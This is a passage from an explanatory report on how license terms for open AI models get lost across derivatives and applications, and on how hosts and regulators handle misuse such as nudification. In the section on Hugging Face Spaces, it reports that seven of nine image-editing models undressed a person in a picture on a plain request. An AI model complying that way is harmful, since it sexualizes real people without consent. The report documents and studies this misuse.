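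The last eight places in the ranking include two licenses that restrict use, OpenRAIL and a noncommercial Creative Commons license, so the ranking does not run strictly from restrictive to permissive. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure toward openness outweighs fear of legal enforcement, but uploaders who pick Apache 2.0 or MIT out of habit could produce much the same pattern. Some license changes are also legal, such as putting a stricter license on a derivative of an Apache 2.0 model while keeping the required notices.

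In another respect the 15% figure understates the problem, because a derivative can copy a label that is already wrong. Suppose a developer fine-tunes Gemma and labels the result MIT, and 50 people then publish quantized copies of it, also labeled MIT. The label changes in only one of the 51 parent-child links, about 2%, but all 51 derivatives contain Gemma's weights without its license. The figure also excludes models whose uploaders name no parent. Only 29.6% of Hugging Face models named a parent in August 2025, according to Jewitt and colleagues, though many of the others may be originals.

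### From a model to an application

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, compared the licenses of models with those of the software projects that use them. From data on 1.6 million models, they selected the 9,112 with more than 20 likes and searched GitHub for Python files containing their names. They then analyzed the structure of each file to exclude mentions in comments, and kept files that matched one of about 11,000 known ways of running a model. This left about 136,000 projects that used 6,999 models. They used a scanner to identify the licenses in each project.

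They judged 128,568 of the 362,424 links between a model and an application (35.5%) to be violations. They also measured how often an application had the same kind of license as its model. The last column below uses the same study's data to show how common each kind was among all the applications' licenses.

| Model's license | Applications with the same kind of license | Share of all application licenses |
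|---|---|---|
| AI-specific, such as Llama or OpenRAIL | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Share-alike, such as CC BY-SA | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Noncommercial | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| Copyleft | 25.3% | 6.3% |
| Permissive | 91.9% | 90.6% |

Permissive terms seem to survive almost perfectly, but about nine in ten programs unrelated to the model would be permissive anyway. The 0.4% figure for AI-specific licenses means little for a similar reason, because those licenses are written for models and a programmer has no reason to choose one for ordinary code. Copyleft and noncommercial licenses appear several times more often in programs that use a model with the same kind of license than in other programs. Some programmers may take the model's license into account, or people who like such licenses may use each other's work.

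A later study, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application and found somewhat higher rates. AI-specific license labels survived the step from model to application in 4.2% of cases and copyleft labels in 39.0%. The sample covers only popular models that declare their training data, which few do.

### How 35.5% becomes 3.2% or 1.1%

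The number of violations an audit finds depends on its compatibility matrix, a table showing which licenses people may combine. Jewitt and colleagues built their own for the 2025 audit and compared it with two others. The matrix behind the European Commission's Licensing Assistant flagged 3.2% of the links between models and applications, and one from a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues flagged 1.1%.

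Most of the gap comes from one rule. Jewitt and colleagues took AI-specific licenses to require every application using the model to include the model's terms, even if the application's own code has a different license. Matrices designed for ordinary software have no equivalent rule. Links from models with AI-specific licenses made up at least 110,701 of the 128,568 violations, and without them the violation rate drops to 4.9%. The remaining difference probably reflects how strictly each matrix treats noncommercial and copyleft terms.

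The rule is too broad, because many programs use models without distributing them. Suppose a student writes a program that summarizes articles and publishes it on GitHub under the MIT License. The code names a Llama model, but the project contains no weights. People who run the program download the model from Meta's page on Hugging Face, where they must first accept Meta's license. Anyone who distributes Llama must include Meta's agreement, but the student has distributed only the model's name. The audit's method would still flag the project, because its code loads Llama and its files don't include Llama's terms.

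The same code could also reach users in ways that do trigger Meta's terms.

| How the student releases the program | What users receive | What Meta's license requires | Flagged by the audit's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that loads Llama by name | The student's code | Probably nothing from the student | Yes |
| An installer that includes the weights | The code and Meta's weights | A copy of the agreement and "Built with Llama" | Yes |
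| A website that runs the model | Summaries | "Built with Llama" on the site | Yes, if the code is on GitHub |

Jewitt and colleagues searched for code that loads a model, not for the weights, so their data can't show which programs contained or served the model. If one flagged link in 20 involved such a program, the true violation rate would be about 1.8%. One in 20 is a guess, and nobody has measured the real proportion. The lower figures of 3.2% and 1.1% are no better as estimates, because a matrix without rules for AI licenses would also miss the installer that contains Meta's weights.

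A program can break no license and still leave its users unaware of a model's license restrictions. Jewitt and colleagues give the example of ai-gradio, a GitHub project that can use SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, whose license forbids commercial use. The project declares no license and includes no warning about the restriction. The model's page shows the noncommercial label, but a company that installs ai-gradio may never open that page.

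### Permissive labels without the license

In the audit published in February 2026, Jewitt and colleagues checked whether permissively labeled models came with the license text and copyright notice that later users must keep. Of 4,077 models labeled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD, 95.8% lacked the full license text, and only 132 (3.2%) had both the text and a copyright notice. About three quarters of the GitHub applications in the same audit had both. Among 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed verified organizations on Hugging Face, only seven had both.

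The researchers searched only files with likely names, such as LICENSE or README, so they could have missed license text stored elsewhere. To check, they scanned every file of 364 models and found only eight in which the quicker search had missed every license. Missed files therefore cannot explain the result.

Uploading a model to Hugging Face distributes its weights, so someone who uploads another developer's MIT-licensed model without the license text breaches the license, as Rakuten did with a DeepSeek model. The original developer needs no permission to publish their own work, so they can omit the text without a breach, but later users then have no notice to pass on. For example, the small language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has an Apache 2.0 label but no license text, and 907 applications in the audit depended on it.

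A judge would probably treat an owner's "Apache 2.0" label as permission on the well-known terms of that license, even if the license text is missing. The label means much less if the uploader did not own the model. Jewitt and colleagues take a more cautious view, arguing that a label without the text leaves the permission unclear, so ordinary copyright may apply and only the author may copy the work.

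They then traced the few models with complete notices into the applications that use them. In 121 of 2,104 links (5.75%), the application reproduced the model's copyright notice word for word. Many of the other applications may have loaded the model by name, as the student's program does, and the MIT License requires the notice only in copies of the software. So the 5.75% shows how rarely credit reaches an application's files, but not how many programmers broke a license.

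### Wrong labels, missing notices and forbidden uses

A model can have the wrong license label, lack a required notice, or be used in a way its license forbids, and any of these can happen without the others.

| Problem | Example | Evidence needed | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | A fine-tuned Gemma model labeled MIT | The labels of the model and its parent | Laufer and colleagues, in part |
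| Missing notice | A copy of an MIT model without the license text | The files in the upload | Jewitt and colleagues, in February 2026 |
| Forbidden use | A sexual image of a former colleague | The user's request or the image | None of the audits |

Whether a model's license is labeled correctly does not show whether people follow its use restrictions. Somebody who uses the mislabeled Gemma model to sort recipes breaks no restriction, while a harasser can use a model with the right label and every notice in place. StarCoder, a model for writing code, has an AI-specific license. In the July 2026 study, 314 of the 321 StarCoder applications with a known license dropped that label. Jewitt and colleagues point out that those applications keep no record of the license's prohibitions, but nobody checked whether any of the 314 did something the license prohibits.

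Other researchers have come closer to observing misuse. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) searched Hugging Face and Civitai for versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of image models. It found more than 34,000 downloadable versions intended to make pictures of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Some of the people depicted may not mind, and the count is based on how uploaders advertised the models, so it does not show what users made.

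For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics examined popular Spaces, which are small web apps that run models on Hugging Face, and set up some of its own. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those, or about six in ten of all requests, asked the model to undress or otherwise sexualize a person. In 6.7% the target was a minor. People who open an image-editing app are not typical of everyone who uses open models, so these proportions are a poor guide to use elsewhere. But Hugging Face's policy forbids such images, so the requests do show that many people ignore a ban on them when nothing stops them.

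### Why the terms get lost

Hugging Face encourages people to treat a license as a label. An uploader enters it in a field at the top of the model's description, and the site displays it on the page. Its documentation also asks for a license file, but the site does not require one. Jewitt and colleagues found that, among the models and datasets in their audit with license information, 97% gave it in the description and 3% in a separate file. On GitHub, where visitors see the list of files first, most projects had a license file. A label is also easier to change than a file that a program copies along with the weights.

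Many people train models with software that also writes the description and uploads the result, which further reduces documentation. Laufer and colleagues found phrases such as "automatically generated" in about 30% of derivative models' descriptions, and a derivative's description was on average about half as long as its parent's. The phrases appeared in the descriptions of fine-tuned models and adapters, which suggests that the training software produces them. A license field in a template does not help if the uploader leaves it blank or accepts a default without checking the parent's page.

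Habit probably matters as much. Programmers who have published under MIT for years know how to meet its terms, but few have had to pass on a list of forbidden uses. Jewitt and colleagues suggest in the July 2026 study that developers who face terms they cannot satisfy either label their own work as permissively licensed or drop the license. They did not ask any developers, so this is a guess.

Merging fine-tuned models makes it harder to work out which license terms apply. Suppose three people fine-tune the same Llama model. One keeps the Llama label, one chooses a noncommercial license, and one wrongly labels the result Apache 2.0. A fourth person then averages the three sets of weights. The merge contains Meta's weights, so Meta's terms apply, and the second fine-tuner's ban on commercial use may apply too. The label field holds only one license, and Apache 2.0 is the most convenient choice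 even though it is wrong. Laufer and colleagues found that merges are much rarer than other derivatives, so they cannot account for much of the total drift.

Better tools could fix some of these errors. In 86.4% of the violations between models and applications in the 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues' software could suggest an application license that would remove the conflict. Some of the others can't be fixed by relicensing the application, because the conflict comes from the model itself. If a commercial application uses a noncommercial model, its developer has to choose another model or buy permission.

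### What hosts do about wrong labels

Hugging Face already stores a model's license label and, if the uploader provides it, the name of the parent model. It could warn an uploader who chooses MIT for a derivative of Gemma, and Jewitt and colleagues recommend such a check. The check would have flagged some of the 48,000 changes that Laufer and colleagues found. Uploaders could still avoid the warning by not naming a parent, so it would mainly help those who make honest mistakes.

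A developer who finds a mislabeled derivative can email Hugging Face a copyright notice, according to ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*. Takedowns there work much as they did for Meta at GitHub. But the developer has to find each copy and send a notice for it, and most developers have little reason to do that over a missing label on a hobbyist's model.

Some developers also use gated access, which requires users to log in and accept the terms before downloading the original weights, as with Llama. This gives the developer a record of who agreed. Jewitt and colleagues advise developers who need their terms obeyed to use gated access or a separate contract, because a license label alone will not stay with the model when others reuse it. But someone who accepts the terms can still upload a copy without them, as in the earlier example of Ben and Carl.

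### What hosts do about forbidden uses

Hosts act more readily against dangerous content than against licensing errors. Civitai reports its work against child sexual abuse images to Thorn, a nonprofit that fights the sexual exploitation of children. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) gives Civitai's totals for the year to April 2025.

| What Civitai did | Number |
|---|---|
| Removed models optimized to produce child sexual abuse images | 258 |
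| Blocked attempts to upload such models | 380 |
| Took down models after finding that they could produce such images | 282, of which 15 returned with safeguards |
| Removed services that "nudify" people in pictures | 19 |

Thorn did not check these figures, and the total of 380 blocked uploads is hard to reconcile with Thorn (2025), an earlier report that lists more than 400 six months before, in October 2024. The numbers of removed models are consistent, rising from 183 in January to 258 in April.

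Civitai mostly removes models in response to user reports. Moderators verify the report, delete the model and add its hash, a digital fingerprint of the file, to a list. The site blocks identical uploads and searches its collection every day for other copies. Even a small change to the weights gives a file a new hash, so someone who trains the model a little further can upload it again. As of April 2025, Civitai did not test new models before publishing them. Its moderators looked for nudifying tools by searching titles and descriptions, which works only if the uploader says what the tool is for. The company said moderation tools took about a quarter of its development time.

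Civitai can see much more when people generate images on its own servers. By January 2025 it had detected over 252,000 prompts that broke its rules and had banned 17,436 accounts. It allows some models to run only on its servers, where it can filter requests and results. Users still get the variety of open models but can't download these ones, so Civitai keeps the control that a developer gives up by publishing weights.

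Civitai's ban on models of real people in May 2025 was much broader. Besides pressure from payment companies, the site cited new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. By July, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

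Hugging Face has rules against this material too. It bans all sexual content involving minors and anything illegal, and can delete content and suspend accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. It also requires uploaders of models that could produce child sexual abuse images to reduce that risk before publishing. Enforcement has looked uneven. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that some or all of the content identified in an earlier investigation was gone, but most of the users identified still seemed to have their accounts. Hugging Face relied on journalists to point out the models, just as Civitai relied on its users.

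Hugging Face could look for more of this misuse itself, at least in the apps it runs. AI Forensics found signs that only 3% of the Spaces it audited checked the images they produced. It also asked nine leading image-editing models to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven did so in response to a plain request. In August 2026 the group built a prototype that automatically runs this kind of test on Spaces. Testing a downloadable model the same way would take more computing power, and Hugging Face would still not see what people did with the model after downloading it.

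Regulators have begun to push hosts in this direction. In July 2026 the European Commission said it was examining AI Forensics' findings, and pointed to the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). The AI Act now applies to systems that generate nonconsensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, including nudification apps, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Like San Francisco's city attorney, a regulator enforcing that ban does not have to rely on a license.
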